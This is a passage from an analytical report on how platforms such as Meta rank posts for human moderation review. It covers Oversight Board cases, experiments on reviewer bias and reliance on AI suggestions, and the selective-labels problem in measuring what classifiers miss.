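Gocmen and colleagues illustrate this with an example, restated here in terms of views. Each day a text post and a video arrive, equally likely to be violations, and there is time for one review. The text post will get 2,000 views a day for five days. The video will get 3,000 views on its first day, and is then equally likely to get either none or 6,000 a day for the next four days.

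Both rules that use views pick the new video every day because it has more views on the first day and a higher expected total, 15,000 compared with 10,000 for the text post. Moderators never review the text posts, so the platform fails to prevent 10,000 views a day.

The platform does better to wait a day before deciding whether to review each new video. If the video takes off, the reviewer checks it the next day. Otherwise, the reviewer checks a new text post. The platform then fails to prevent 3,000 views of each new video and, on half of the days, 10,000 views of a text post. That averages 8,000 views a day, 20% fewer than without the wait.

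The practical version of this idea caps predicted future views, so a small chance of a huge audience counts for less. In simulations using the viewing histories of 14,041 YouTube videos, it reduced views of violating content by at least 3.6% compared with the two existing rules that use views, or matched their results with 11% to 20% fewer reviews.

These gains come from simulations in which each video had a random probability of being a violation, but on a real platform, violations may spread differently from other posts. The measure also counts a view of spam and a view of a threat equally. Waiting a day to see whether a post spreads is sensible for spam but could be disastrous for a threat.

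LinkedIn's simpler method still seems to have helped. In an account quoted by Social Media Today, the company says that its models put probable violations first and probably harmless posts last, which cut the average time to catch a violation by about 60%. But that average can include only violations that LinkedIn caught, so it leaves out any that stayed at the bottom of the queue. LinkedIn also says that its software decides about 10% of queued posts by itself, more accurately than a typical reviewer.

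There is less evidence about other platforms. Like Meta, YouTube and Snapchat measure the share of views that go to violating content. This suggests they have similar priorities, but it doesn't show how they order their queues.

### What Meta's field test found

Meta tested its new ranking system on real review work from 9 to 20 August 2021. The existing system used a single model to rank posts for all types of violation, while the new one combined the specialised classifiers as described above. Reviewers handled 1,184,526 jobs under the old system and 963,908 under the new one.

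With the same reviewing capacity, the new system increased the total value of reviewed posts by 13%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the test is good evidence of an improvement, but the size of that improvement is very uncertain. Meta estimated that the old system would have needed another 780,000 hours of reviewers' time a year, or roughly 400 full-time jobs, to do as well.

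The 13% is a gain in integrity value, which depends on Meta's own weights. It does not mean reviewers found 13% more violations. A ranking that moved reviewers from many small violations to a few widely seen ones could raise integrity value while reducing the number of posts they removed.

The test covered many languages and regions, but Meta dropped Dari, Pashto and Urdu partway through because of "world events". The Taliban captured Kabul on 15 August. The published result therefore excludes the markets where a crisis was putting the most strain on moderation, though Meta may have had good reasons not to experiment on users in the region then.

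The test is more than five years old, and language models have since replaced much of Meta's human review. The result is evidence that better ranking can help, but it provides little information about how well Meta's current system works.

### How a queue can starve

A platform with several queues also has to decide which one an available reviewer should work on. If it always picks the most important queue that still has items, the others may not be reviewed at all.

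Suppose ten reviewers can check 1,000 posts a day between them. The self-harm queue receives 1,000 posts a day and the hate speech queue receives 500. If self-harm always comes first, nobody reviews any hate speech, including posts far more serious than the mildest item in the self-harm queue. Makhijani and colleagues call this starving a queue. It can happen whenever the same reviewers can also work on a more important queue.

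One remedy is to give each queue a share of the reviewers' time. With a 60:40 split, a free reviewer has a 60% chance of getting a post from the self-harm queue and a 40% chance of getting one from the hate speech queue. In a day of 1,000 reviews, about 600 would be of self-harm posts and 400 of hate speech posts, with the most important posts taken from each queue.

The Facebook researchers compared these approaches by simulating 51 queues in three groups, A, B and C. Most of the valuable work was in A and C. Strict ranking put A first, then B, then C. The alternative gave 40% of reviewing time to B and the other 60% to A and C, with A ahead of C.

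When reviewers were scarce, strict ranking prevented more harm because nearly all the effort went to A. With more reviewers, the 60:40 split did better, because under strict ranking reviewers had to get through B before they reached the valuable posts in C. A ranking that works well during a shortage can therefore work poorly once the platform hires more people.

The same study includes two formulas for ordering posts within a queue. The first is for queues with a deadline:

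priority = probability of escalation + α × waiting factor

Escalation here means that a post needs urgent handling, and the waiting factor rises with the time a post has spent in the queue. The platform chooses α, the weight it gives to waiting. With a higher α, fewer posts miss the deadline, but urgent posts wait longer. Unlike Meta's value formula, this one moves a post up as it waits, so an unpopular post is eventually reviewed.

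The second formula is for monitoring posts that spread quickly, with extra priority for civic, health and COVID-19 topics:

priority = predicted views × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃)

Each p is the probability that the post is about one of the three topics, and each w is the weight the platform gives that topic. If all the weights are 4, a post with a 50% chance of being about health has its predicted views doubled. A post with a 20% chance gets no boost, because 4 × 0.2 is less than 1.

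In the simulations, raising the weights led reviewers to cover more of the chosen topics but fewer widely seen posts overall. A weight of about 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain on the chosen topics, with a modest loss of coverage elsewhere. The weights reflect a decision that mistakes about elections or health matter more than mistakes about other subjects, and they do not depend on whether a post is likely to break a rule.

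### Waiting in different languages

A high ranking score does little to speed up review if no available moderator can read the post. A Burmese post waits mainly behind other Burmese posts for moderators who read Burmese, so two posts with the same score but in different languages can wait for very different times.

Small differences in staffing can have a large effect on how long content waits. Makhijani and colleagues simulated moving one queue from reviewers in India and the Philippines to a team in Texas. Total reviewer hours stayed the same, but the share of time reviewers were busy rose from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average wait rose from about 3 minutes to about 22. The same would apply to a small language team with almost no slack.

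When no reviewer knows a post's language, the system moves the post from one queue to another. In 2020, Facebook's reviewers covered over 50 languages, and the company also used a model that learns from about 100 languages at once, so reviews in one language can improve detection in others. This may help software rank posts in smaller languages, but it does not add reviewers for them.

None of this shows how long posts in each language wait at Meta, which would require figures broken down by language. The Oversight Board asked the company to publish comparable data on the accuracy of hate speech enforcement across languages. Meta initially offered to share the data with the Board confidentially.

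### Twelve reports about a Polish post

In April 2023, a Facebook user in Poland whose profile said "I am a transphobe" posted a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag. The text on it read "Curtains that hang themselves", below the words "spring cleaning" and a heart. The post encouraged transgender people to kill themselves. The Oversight Board's *Post in Polish targeting trans people* describes what happened when users complained.

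Eleven people reported the post a total of 12 times in April and May. Meta's software closed ten of the reports without sending them to a reviewer. It gave the first hate speech report low priority because of "a low severity and a low virality score". It then treated later hate speech reports as duplicates, so no one reviewed any of them.

The other two reports, made under the rules on suicide and self-injury, both reached reviewers. Meta said these reviewers had the training and tools to act on violations outside their own queue, including hate speech. Both reviewers decided that the post broke no rule.

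Three users appealed. One appeal, under the self-injury rules, went to a reviewer, who also left the post up. Software closed the other two, which concerned hate speech, as duplicates. One of the users then appealed to the Oversight Board. After the Board selected the case, Meta found that the post broke both sets of rules and removed it. In August, it disabled the account, which already had several other violations.

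The low virality score was probably accurate, since the post had fewer than 50 reactions. The serious mistake was the severity score, because Meta eventually removed the post under the most serious tier of its hate speech rules, as a statement in favour of a group's death.

The formula's constant protects severe posts with small audiences only if the software recognises that they are severe. In the four-post example, the threat had a value of 21,000. If the software had given it a severity of 1 instead of 20, its value would have been 1,050 and it would have come last, even with the constant.

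Merging the reports then made the error harder to correct. The Oversight Board accepted that merging is reasonable on a large platform, but noted that it puts more pressure on the first decision, which also settles the reports that follow. In this case, the first decision on hate speech was a low score assigned by an automated system, and that score also settled the later reports.

A higher place in the queue might not have led to the post's removal, because the three reviewers who saw it all left it up. Meta told the Board that this followed from a strict reading of its guidance, which treats an attack on a flag as an attack on an idea rather than on people. The ranking and the guidance both failed, and fixing only one could have left the post online.

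The Oversight Board suggested the severity score could have taken the user's profile into account. It also thought the most serious hate speech should always get priority. Such priority would help with posts that software identifies correctly, but this post used a pun and a picture, and the software had not recognised it as serious.

Another clue was the number of complaints compared with the size of the audience. Eleven people complained, which is a lot for a post with fewer than 50 reactions. A platform could rank posts partly by this ratio, which would move small posts up the queue if they upset many of the people who see them. But organised groups could use it to push their opponents' posts to the front, so a high ratio would be a better reason to review a post than to remove it.

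A large number of reports does not guarantee the right result. The Oversight Board's *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech* describes a racist comment on Instagram in Ireland that used monkey emojis. Sixty-two people reported it. Meta's software left it up, and so did reviewers after users appealed. Meta removed it in July 2025, only after the Board took the case.

EFF, a digital rights group that commented on the Polish case, called the failure to send such posts to reviewers "a common deficiency". It based this on its own observations and other groups' research, not on a count of closed reports. In 2025, Meta said it was relying more on user reports, and less on its own detection, for hateful conduct and many other violations. This makes the problem more important, because if software ranks the reports about a post badly, the post is now less likely to reach a reviewer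 another way.

### The Christchurch video

The category a user picks when reporting a post can affect how soon a moderator reviews it. Facebook learned this in March 2019, when a gunman used the platform to livestream his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand.

Facebook explains its ranking most fully in Rosen's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. It reviewed reports about live videos faster because there was still a chance to alert the emergency services. In 2018, it extended this to videos that had been live in the past few hours, but only if someone reported them for suicide.

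Nobody reported the Christchurch video during the 17-minute broadcast. The first report came 12 minutes after it ended and, like a number of later ones, gave a reason other than suicide. Facebook would have reviewed these reports faster if they had been made during the broadcast or had cited suicide. Fewer than 200 people watched live, but the video had about 4,000 views by the time Facebook removed it.

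Sonderby (2019), in *Update on New Zealand*, says Facebook took the video down within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. Faster review could not have prevented the views that came before the first user report. Rosen does not say how long that report waited, so it is unclear how many of the 4,000 views faster review would have prevented.

Still, the rule was too narrow. Facebook had designed it with suicide in mind, and it did not cover someone killing other people. The company said it would look at adding more categories.

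Sending every suspicious live video to the front of the queue would have caused another problem, because priority review works only when few enough posts receive it. Rosen explains that if software flagged thousands of harmless video game broadcasts, reviewers could miss a real attack among them.

The delay also gave users time to copy the video before Facebook removed it. In the first 24 hours, the company blocked 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more that had got through. A ranking formula that counts only a post's own future views leaves out the harm from copies, because removing the original does not remove them.

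### Cross-check and the accounts Meta is careful with

The main queue ranks posts by the harm they could do if they stay up. Another Meta system, cross-check, ranks posts by the harm of taking them down wrongly. It gives some posts an extra review after software or a reviewer decides they break the rules, but before Meta acts.

Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes two parts of the system, one of which gives extra review to posts from listed accounts. In October 2021, these lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages and groups. They included politicians, news publishers, human rights defenders and valuable advertisers.

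The other part can cover posts from any user. Software ranks them by five factors: how sensitive the topic is, how severe the penalty would be, how likely the decision is to be wrong, how many people the post will probably reach, and how sensitive the account is. The last factor depends largely on the lists, so listed accounts have an advantage here too. Together, the two parts handled several thousand cases a day in 2021, a tiny share of Meta's daily reviews.

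The extra review in such a system could prevent serious mistakes affecting people like journalists and activists. A classifier may wrongly flag a journalist's war footage as a violation, and governments or organised groups may try to silence activists by filing large numbers of reports against them.

A post in cross-check stays up while it waits for another review. Cross-check treats a large predicted audience as a reason to delay removal, even though the main queue reviews such posts sooner so that fewer people see a violation. A widely followed account can therefore break a rule in front of far more people, and for longer, than an ordinary user could.

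Meta told the Oversight Board during the board's 2022 inquiry that decisions on posts from listed users took more than five days on average. Posts often spread fastest soon after they appear, so a removal that late may prevent few views. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* adds that both parts of cross-check had a "consistent backlog of cases".

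Some listed users benefited from more than a delay. According to Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program*, an internal review in 2019 found that these users could break the rules "without any consequences", and that the company's favouritism was widespread and "not publicly defensible". Until September 2020, most employees could add someone to a list. Meta has since limited this to a designated group and introduced annual checks of the lists.

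The Oversight Board recommended separating accounts that need protection for human rights reasons from those that matter to Meta's business. Meta agreed to do so "wherever possible", but said some accounts belong in both groups. It declined to let users apply for protection, because people might exploit the process, and it had no plans to publish its detailed criteria for the same reason. Meta also said it had sped up decisions and reduced the risk of backlogs.

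Personal contacts can also get a post reviewed. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, describes how an abusive account targeted a woman journalist. User reports and automated moderation were not enough, and she had to go through people she knew at Meta before anyone reviewed the content. Meta eventually disabled the account.

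## What reviewers see, and how the selection affects their judgement

Reviewers see a post without most of the context it had on the platform, and they see it after other posts that software also selected. Experiments suggest that both the missing context and the preceding posts can change a reviewer's verdict, although few of these experiments involved professional moderators.

### The reviewer's screen

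At Meta, each reviewer judges posts from a queue one at a time. Meta sometimes adds background, for example about a word that some people use as a slur and others have reclaimed. In its public description of the work, Meta does not say whether reviewers see a classifier's score, how long they have for each post, or what other material they can open.

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 text posts each as "violation" or "no violation". One version of the screen also showed the rule that the post seemed to break. Another tagged the relevant passages with labels such as "target" and "dehumanizing comparison". Moderators took 18 seconds per post on average. With neither aid, the fastest moderator averaged under 7 seconds and the slowest 45. Their everyday screen may look different, since most of them usually judge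 posts that contain more than text.

Neither account gives a time target. Meta's reviewers handled more than 130 items a day in late 2021, which left them under four minutes per item in an eight-hour shift, and less if some of them had the day off.

Platforms also shorten what reviewers have to look at. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020), a survey of the field, describes software that finds the part of a video most likely to break a rule. This saves a lot of time, but a reviewer who watches only that part of a violent video could miss a voice-over elsewhere that condemns the violence.

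Reviewers can also misjudge a reply when they don't see the comment it answers. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022), people labelled 6,846 online comments, either with or without the comment that each one answered. When people who saw both comments judged that a reply challenged another user's hatred, those who saw only the reply agreed just 26% of the time. They labelled 55% of these replies as neutral and 19% as hate. A moderator who sees only the reply might therefore remove a post that opposes abuse.

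Reviewers leave little record of their thinking. In a case about a news outlet, two reviewers wrongly removed a post as praise of a dangerous organisation. Meta could not tell the Oversight Board (2022) why, saying that it does not require reviewers to document their reasons beyond choosing a category. It therefore could not know whether the two had misread the post or misunderstood the rule, and those mistakes would need different fixes.

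### Why reviewers do not see the rest

The best documented reason is capacity. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a system in which software picks out tweets for people to check. About 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most engagement with hateful tweets in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many. The staffing that platforms report was too low for high rates of moderation.

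The same limit affected the news outlet's post. It entered Meta's queue for rechecking removals that may have been mistakes, but never got another review because other posts had higher priority scores and Meta had allotted limited capacity to that market. In mid-2022, fewer than 50 Urdu reviewers worked on this queue, and they split their time between it and other types of review.

Reviewing unflagged posts would also be slow. On the invented platform, about one in 440 of them breaks the rules, so a reviewer who spends 18 seconds on each post would need more than two hours on average to find one violation, compared with about a minute in the ranked queue.

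Meta splits its queues by language and subject, and leaves rechecking removals to outside contractors. This seems to mean that few reviewers ever see what happens to posts outside their own queues, though Meta does not say so.

Harm to reviewers is a documented concern, but it is a weaker explanation for keeping ordinary posts from them. A former TikTok moderator told Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, that the work included child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse. Researchers have tried to make such material easier to bear by blurring images (*But Who Protects the Moderators?*, 2018) or altering hateful text (*HateBuffer*, 2025). The concern is a good reason not to send reviewers looking for more abuse, but it applies much less to ordinary posts, because a random sample of unflagged posts would be far less disturbing than their usual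 queue.

Meta does not describe its reviewers' access rights, but its system of assigned queues suggests that they cannot browse freely. Privacy would be an obvious reason for such a limit, since unflagged posts include those that people shared only with friends.

### Relying on the machine's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says its strength depends on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of bias in moderation, cites earlier research in which human moderators relied too heavily on algorithms' suggestions.

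A recent experiment shows how much presentation matters. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people to report illegal posts in a simulated feed and choose which provision of German law each post broke. A third had no AI help, a third saw a single AI-suggested provision with a short reason, and the rest saw AI arguments for and against several provisions. Everyone with AI help dealt with two illegal posts, and the researchers made the AI wrong about one of them.

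| AI help | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Median time when the AI was right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

The small advantage of the single suggestion when the AI was right could be due to chance, but its disadvantage when the AI was wrong is too large to be explained that way. Plausible mistakes did the most damage. People more often noticed a mistake when the suggested law had nothing to do with the post.

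Taken at face value, the percentages mean that the single suggestion produces more correct answers than the arguments only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the single suggestion gives about 85% correct answers and the arguments give 82%. If it is right 60% of the time, the figures are 70% and 79%.

Many language models would meet that standard on ordinary posts. But platforms often send reviewers the posts their software is unsure about, where its verdict is least reliable. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied this situation at Google DeepMind using a different task, checking facts in 1,918 AI-written sentences. Their AI checker was right 87.7% of the time overall but only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. The majority verdict of several people was right on 71.3%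 of those 280 sentences.

Leaving the uncertain sentences to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. When they could also see the AI's search results and quotations, accuracy rose to 91.3%. Showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning or confidence as well made them rely too much on the AI. As people got better at the task, the evidence stopped helping, and help that pushed them towards an answer began to do harm.

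The clearest gain in accuracy for moderation itself comes from *ComplLLM* (2026), in which 232 people judged whether conversations between users and chatbots were toxic. They always saw the verdict of one group of earlier raters, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of all raters. Their accuracy was 49.8% without further help and 48.2% when they also saw a model's direct prediction. Short cues about what the earlier group tended to miss raised it to 60.9%, which still left about four in ten answers wrong.

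Explanations can also help when they come with a verdict. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Those who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw a language model's explanation scored 72.5%. The AI alone scored 60%. Even with the explanation, people caught fewer than half of the AI's mistakes. An exam question has one right answer that a careful reader can work out, which is often not true of a joke or an insult.

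Professional moderators may be harder to sway. In the Snapchat test, tagged passages made them 1.34 seconds (7.4%) faster per post, without a significant change in accuracy. This held even for the tenth of posts where the researchers had deliberately supplied a wrong explanation. But the tags came from human annotators, so the test is weak evidence of how moderators would respond to fluent explanations from a language model.

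*AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) reports an experiment on volunteer moderation, modelled on Community Notes, in which users write corrections to other people's posts. As its title indicates, AI feedback helped when writers engaged with arguments against their notes. Like the study of illegal posts, this suggests that AI is more useful for raising objections than for supplying an answer.

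### How often violations appear

Ranking makes violations far more common in a reviewer's queue than on the platform. Similarly, *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin lesion images, notes that cancer may appear in 0.5% of breast screening images but is much more common among images that a first check found suspicious.

The frequency also changes whenever engineers adjust the software. On the invented platform, 30% of the posts that reviewers see break the rules when the threshold for automatic removal is 0.95. If the platform lowers the threshold to 0.80, the software removes many of the clearest violations before reviewers see them, and the share falls to 15%. At 0.99, the share rises to 45%. Reviewers' idea of a typical post could therefore change a great deal even if the rules and what users publish stay the same.

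Psychologists have found two opposite reactions when the thing people are looking for becomes rare. One is to miss a larger share of it. In a simulated baggage check, observers looking for guns and knives in X-ray images missed a considerably larger share when 2% of bags contained a weapon than when 50% did, mainly because they became less willing to call an unclear object a weapon.

The other reaction is to widen the definition. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked 84 Harvard students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. At first, a third were ethical, a third ambiguous and a third unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people an itch-causing plant as a remedy for itching.

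After 96 proposals, the researchers gradually cut the share of unethical proposals to about 4% for half of the students. By the end, these students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start. The students whose mix stayed the same did not change how often they rejected ambiguous proposals.

The same team found this effect with threatening faces and with dots that ranged from purple to blue. In the dot experiments, it persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they paid people to be consistent. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed, and people called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

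*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation for the two reactions. In the study, 51 people judged coloured dots as the share of blue ones fell from 50% to 10%. People who were told after each dot whether they had been right became stricter about what counted as blue, while those who got no feedback became looser. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how often they are answering "not blue" and start to answer "blue" more. People with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms, where they called a dot blue when it wasn't, and answer "blue" less.

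For moderators, the direction of the effect would therefore depend partly on the feedback they get on their past decisions. A reviewer who gets no feedback might start to remove borderline posts as clear violations become rarer. One who hears mainly about successful appeals against removals might start to miss violations. A platform could test both predictions by comparing teams that get different feedback.

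The experiments resemble moderation in some ways. Moderators make long runs of yes-or-no decisions, many of them about unclear cases, and the students' starting share of 33% is close to the 30% on the invented platform. But the students had no detailed rulebook, and people saw each dot for only half a second. Moderators have training and written definitions, which may keep their standards steadier. The experiments also reduced the frequency by much more than a drop from 30% to 15%, so any effect of such a drop could be small.

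### The question and the queue's category

A reviewer in a hate speech queue already suspects that a post is hate speech, and the wording on the screen may add to that suspicion. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 people label the same 3,000 tweets in five different ways. When a single screen offered "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither", people labelled 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. The figure was 33.5% when people checked all their tweets for hate speech first and then went through them again for offensive language.

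Reviewers' judgements also depend on whether the screen asks about facts or about the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with 2,000 forum comments and invented guidelines. Some people answered whether a comment had any of three features, without knowing that the guidelines banned them. Others read the guidelines and decided whether the comment broke them. More comments counted as violations when people were asked about features, although the average difference was under 8 percentage points. A platform that has reviewers tick features and lets software work out the verdict may therefore remove more content than a platform that asks reviewers for the verdict directly.

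These experiments changed the question reviewers were asked, not the queue. The Snapchat test comes closer to testing the queue's effect, because one version of the screen showed moderators which rule a post was suspected of breaking. Moderators were no less accurate when they saw the rule, even if the post was harmless or the rule shown was the wrong one. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they had looked at the rule only when in doubt, and 12% said they had ignored it. Experienced moderators may therefore resist a misleading label better than the other studies suggest.

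But that test used only hate speech rules, so it could not show what happens when a post lands in an unrelated queue, as the Polish post did when it went to self-injury reviewers. A platform could find out by sending the same few hundred posts through two queues and comparing the decisions.

### Changes to the review process, and what they cost

A platform can hide the software's verdict until the reviewer has made a first decision. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance on the software. But if a second look adds 4 seconds to an 18-second review, the invented platform's reviewers get through about 1,800 fewer posts a day. The posts they miss are the lowest-ranked of those they now review. About 15% of these break the rules, so roughly 270 more violations stay up.

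If all mistakes count equally, the second look would have to correct an error in more than 3% of the remaining reviews to be worthwhile. Showing the verdict only when it differs from the reviewer's would lower that threshold. Reviewers could still see evidence from the start, such as the comment a post replies to or the meaning of a slang word.

Mixing in random posts is of limited use for improving reviewers' judgement. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 daily reviews went to posts that software had left alone. Reviewers would find about one violation among them and miss as many as 75 that they would otherwise have found. The share of violations among the posts they review would barely change. A much larger random share would make violations rare, the condition that shifted people's standards in the experiments. Random posts are mainly useful for measuring what the software misses.

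To detect shifting standards, a platform could instead mix borderline posts on which specialists have already agreed into the queue, and check whether reviewers' answers change over the months. Reviewing a hundred of these a day would take 1% of the hypothetical platform's reviewing time. Staff would have to replace the posts regularly, because the rules change and reviewers may learn to recognise them.

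Recording reasons would have helped Meta explain the removal of the news outlet's post, but it can discourage disagreement if reviewers have to explain only when they overrule the software. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company emissions reports. Some had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer of the wrong figures. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer, but a platform that relies on reviewers to catch its software's mistakes would still miss more of them.

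The extra work should therefore be the same whether a reviewer agrees or disagrees with the software. It would be less work to ask for a reason in only a random tenth of cases, and only after the reviewer has decided, so that nobody can avoid the question by agreeing.

For the hardest or most serious posts, a platform can pay for several independent reviews. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared professional reviewers with specialists in two policy areas. The majority verdict of three reviewers scored 3.4 and 2.7 points higher than a single review on F1, which combines precision and recall. Three reviews cost three times as much as one, and they are independent only if reviewers cannot see each other's decisions.

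## Why reviewed items cannot show what was missed

Even reviewers who never made a mistake could not show a platform how much it misses, because they judge only the posts its software selects. A violation the software overlooked therefore looks the same in the platform's records as a harmless post.

### What the records contain

On the invented platform, violations make up 1% of all posts and about 0.32% of unreviewed posts, but 30% of reviewed posts. An engineer who applied that 30% rate to all 1,000,000 posts would estimate 300,000 violations a day, 30 times the true number.

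Recall, by contrast, is overestimated. To calculate it, the platform needs the total number of violations, but it knows only about those that software removed or reviewers confirmed. The platform removed all of those, so recall appears to be 100% even if it missed almost every violation.

| Measure | According to the records | In reality |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of posts that break the rules | 30% | 1% |
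| Share of violations that software removed or flagged | 100% | 78% |
| Recall of software and reviewers together | 100% | 68% |

The middle row shows the share of violations that the software detected. It removed 3,800 and flagged another 4,000, for a total of 7,800 out of 10,000, or 78%. The share calculated from the records is 100% because reviewers in this example see only flagged posts, so they never find violations the software missed.

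The records put only very loose limits on the true recall. Even if the staff knew that 3,800 of the automatic removals were correct, the 986,000 posts in the unreviewed pool could all be violations or all be harmless, so recall could be anywhere from 0.7% to 100%.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) similarly argues that appeals are nearly useless for estimating the number of errors but very useful for setting a minimum. On the invented platform, software wrongly removes 200 posts. If users appeal 60 of the removals and win, the platform knows it made at least 60 mistakes. It can't infer the total of 200, because people who appeal may differ from people who don't. Successful user reports likewise give a minimum number of violations that the software missed.

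### Medical tests and bail decisions

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors often confirm a diagnosis with a second, more reliable test, but mainly in patients whose first test was positive. For example, they recommend a prostate biopsy only when a man's PSA blood test is above a certain level, so they have little information about cancer in men below it.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those 75 have the disease. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those 40 have the disease. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan catches 50 of 55 cases, or 91%.

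But those 40 patients represent 400. If 5 in 40 have the disease, there are probably about 50 cases among all the patients with normal scans. By the same reasoning, there are about 67 among the patients with abnormal scans. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

Begg and Greenes developed this correction, which works only if some patients with normal scans have a biopsy and if nothing except the scan result affects who has one. A single case can also change the result a lot. The corrected figure would be 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cases, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. This problem is worse for platforms. On the invented platform, a random check of 500 unflagged posts would find about one violation on average, so finding none would prove very little.

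Researchers can easily overlook the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Using a different standard for negative results can also mislead. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of scans for blood clots in the lung. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. A platform does something similar if it assumes a post is harmless because nobody complained, which is a poor assumption in a group whose members all share the same prejudice.

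The term "selective labels" comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. One of their examples is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. Judges may also act on unrecorded information, such as how a defendant behaves in court. The medical correction then fails, because two defendants with the same record may have seemed very different to the judge.

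A method called contraction relies on some judges releasing more defendants than others. It takes the defendants whom a lenient judge released and lets an algorithm choose which of them to detain, until the share released is as small as a stricter judge's. Researchers can then compare how many of the people released by the algorithm and by the stricter judge failed to appear in court. A platform could do something similar by applying a lower review threshold to a random sample of posts and using the verdicts to test higher thresholds. It would still learn nothing about posts below the lowest threshold it tried.

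A platform has a record of the scores its software used to select posts for review. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for selection often fail even when every reason for selecting a case is recorded. These corrections give extra weight to the few reviewed cases that resemble the unreviewed ones, so they can't help with a kind of case that nobody ever reviews.

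The paper suggests filling such gaps with experts' decisions where the experts consistently agree and there is reason to think their agreement reflects expertise. This would be risky on a platform where software selects what gets reviewed, because software can consistently leave up the same kind of post and be wrong every time.

### Why a better classifier can look worse

Missing verdicts also make it hard to compare a new classifier with the current one. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. Its records showed repayment only for loans that human officers had approved. He could therefore check whether the model would have been right to refuse one of those loans, but not whether it would have been right to approve a loan the officers had refused.

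Suppose the invented platform tests a new classifier that would also send reviewers 10,000 posts a day. Reviewers have already judged 8,000 of these, including 2,800 violations. The current software does not send the other 2,000 for review, and 700 of them are violations. The new classifier would therefore find 3,500 violations, compared with 3,000 now.

The engineers have verdicts for only 8,000 of these posts. They can see that the new classifier misses 200 known violations, but not that it finds 700 new ones. If they count posts without a verdict as harmless, 28% of the posts it selects appear to break the rules, although 35% actually do. The figure for the current system is 30%.

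A more careful engineer would report that the new classifier finds between 2,800 and 4,800 violations, depending on how many of the 2,000 unjudged posts break the rules. D'Amour explains that the uncertainty in such a comparison is proportional to the number of cases that only the new system would have selected. The range is therefore widest for a classifier that selects many posts the old system did not, which is the kind of classifier a platform with blind spots needs.

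A live test largely avoids this problem. D'Amour discusses a proof by Ben-Michael and colleagues that a randomised trial can measure the difference in errors between two working systems, even though nobody knows either system's total. If each system gets a random half of the posts, both halves contain about the same number of violations. A system that finds 500 more than the other therefore leaves about 500 fewer up. Meta's 2021 field test could show in this way that the new ranking beat the old one, but not how much either missed.

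Simulations have a similar problem, because nobody knows which unreviewed posts are violations. Gocmen and colleagues therefore judged their ranking rules by predicted views of violations. If a classifier gives a real violation a 1% chance of breaking the rules, the simulation counts only 1% of its views as harm, so a ranking that never reaches the post loses almost nothing. They did check that their gains persisted when the probabilities were badly calibrated or changed as reviews came in.

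### How a classifier trains on its own choices

Reviewers' decisions train the classifier, which then helps choose the next posts for review. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a research review, describes the same loop in software that suggests products or videos, where users can react only to items the system shows them. Training on those reactions makes the data less representative, and testing on them hides the problem.

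Suppose a group on the invented platform starts using the name of a fruit as a coded slur, in 200 posts a day. The classifier's training data contains no examples of this use, so it scores the posts 0.02. Reviewers have time only for posts that score above 0.30, so they see none of these.

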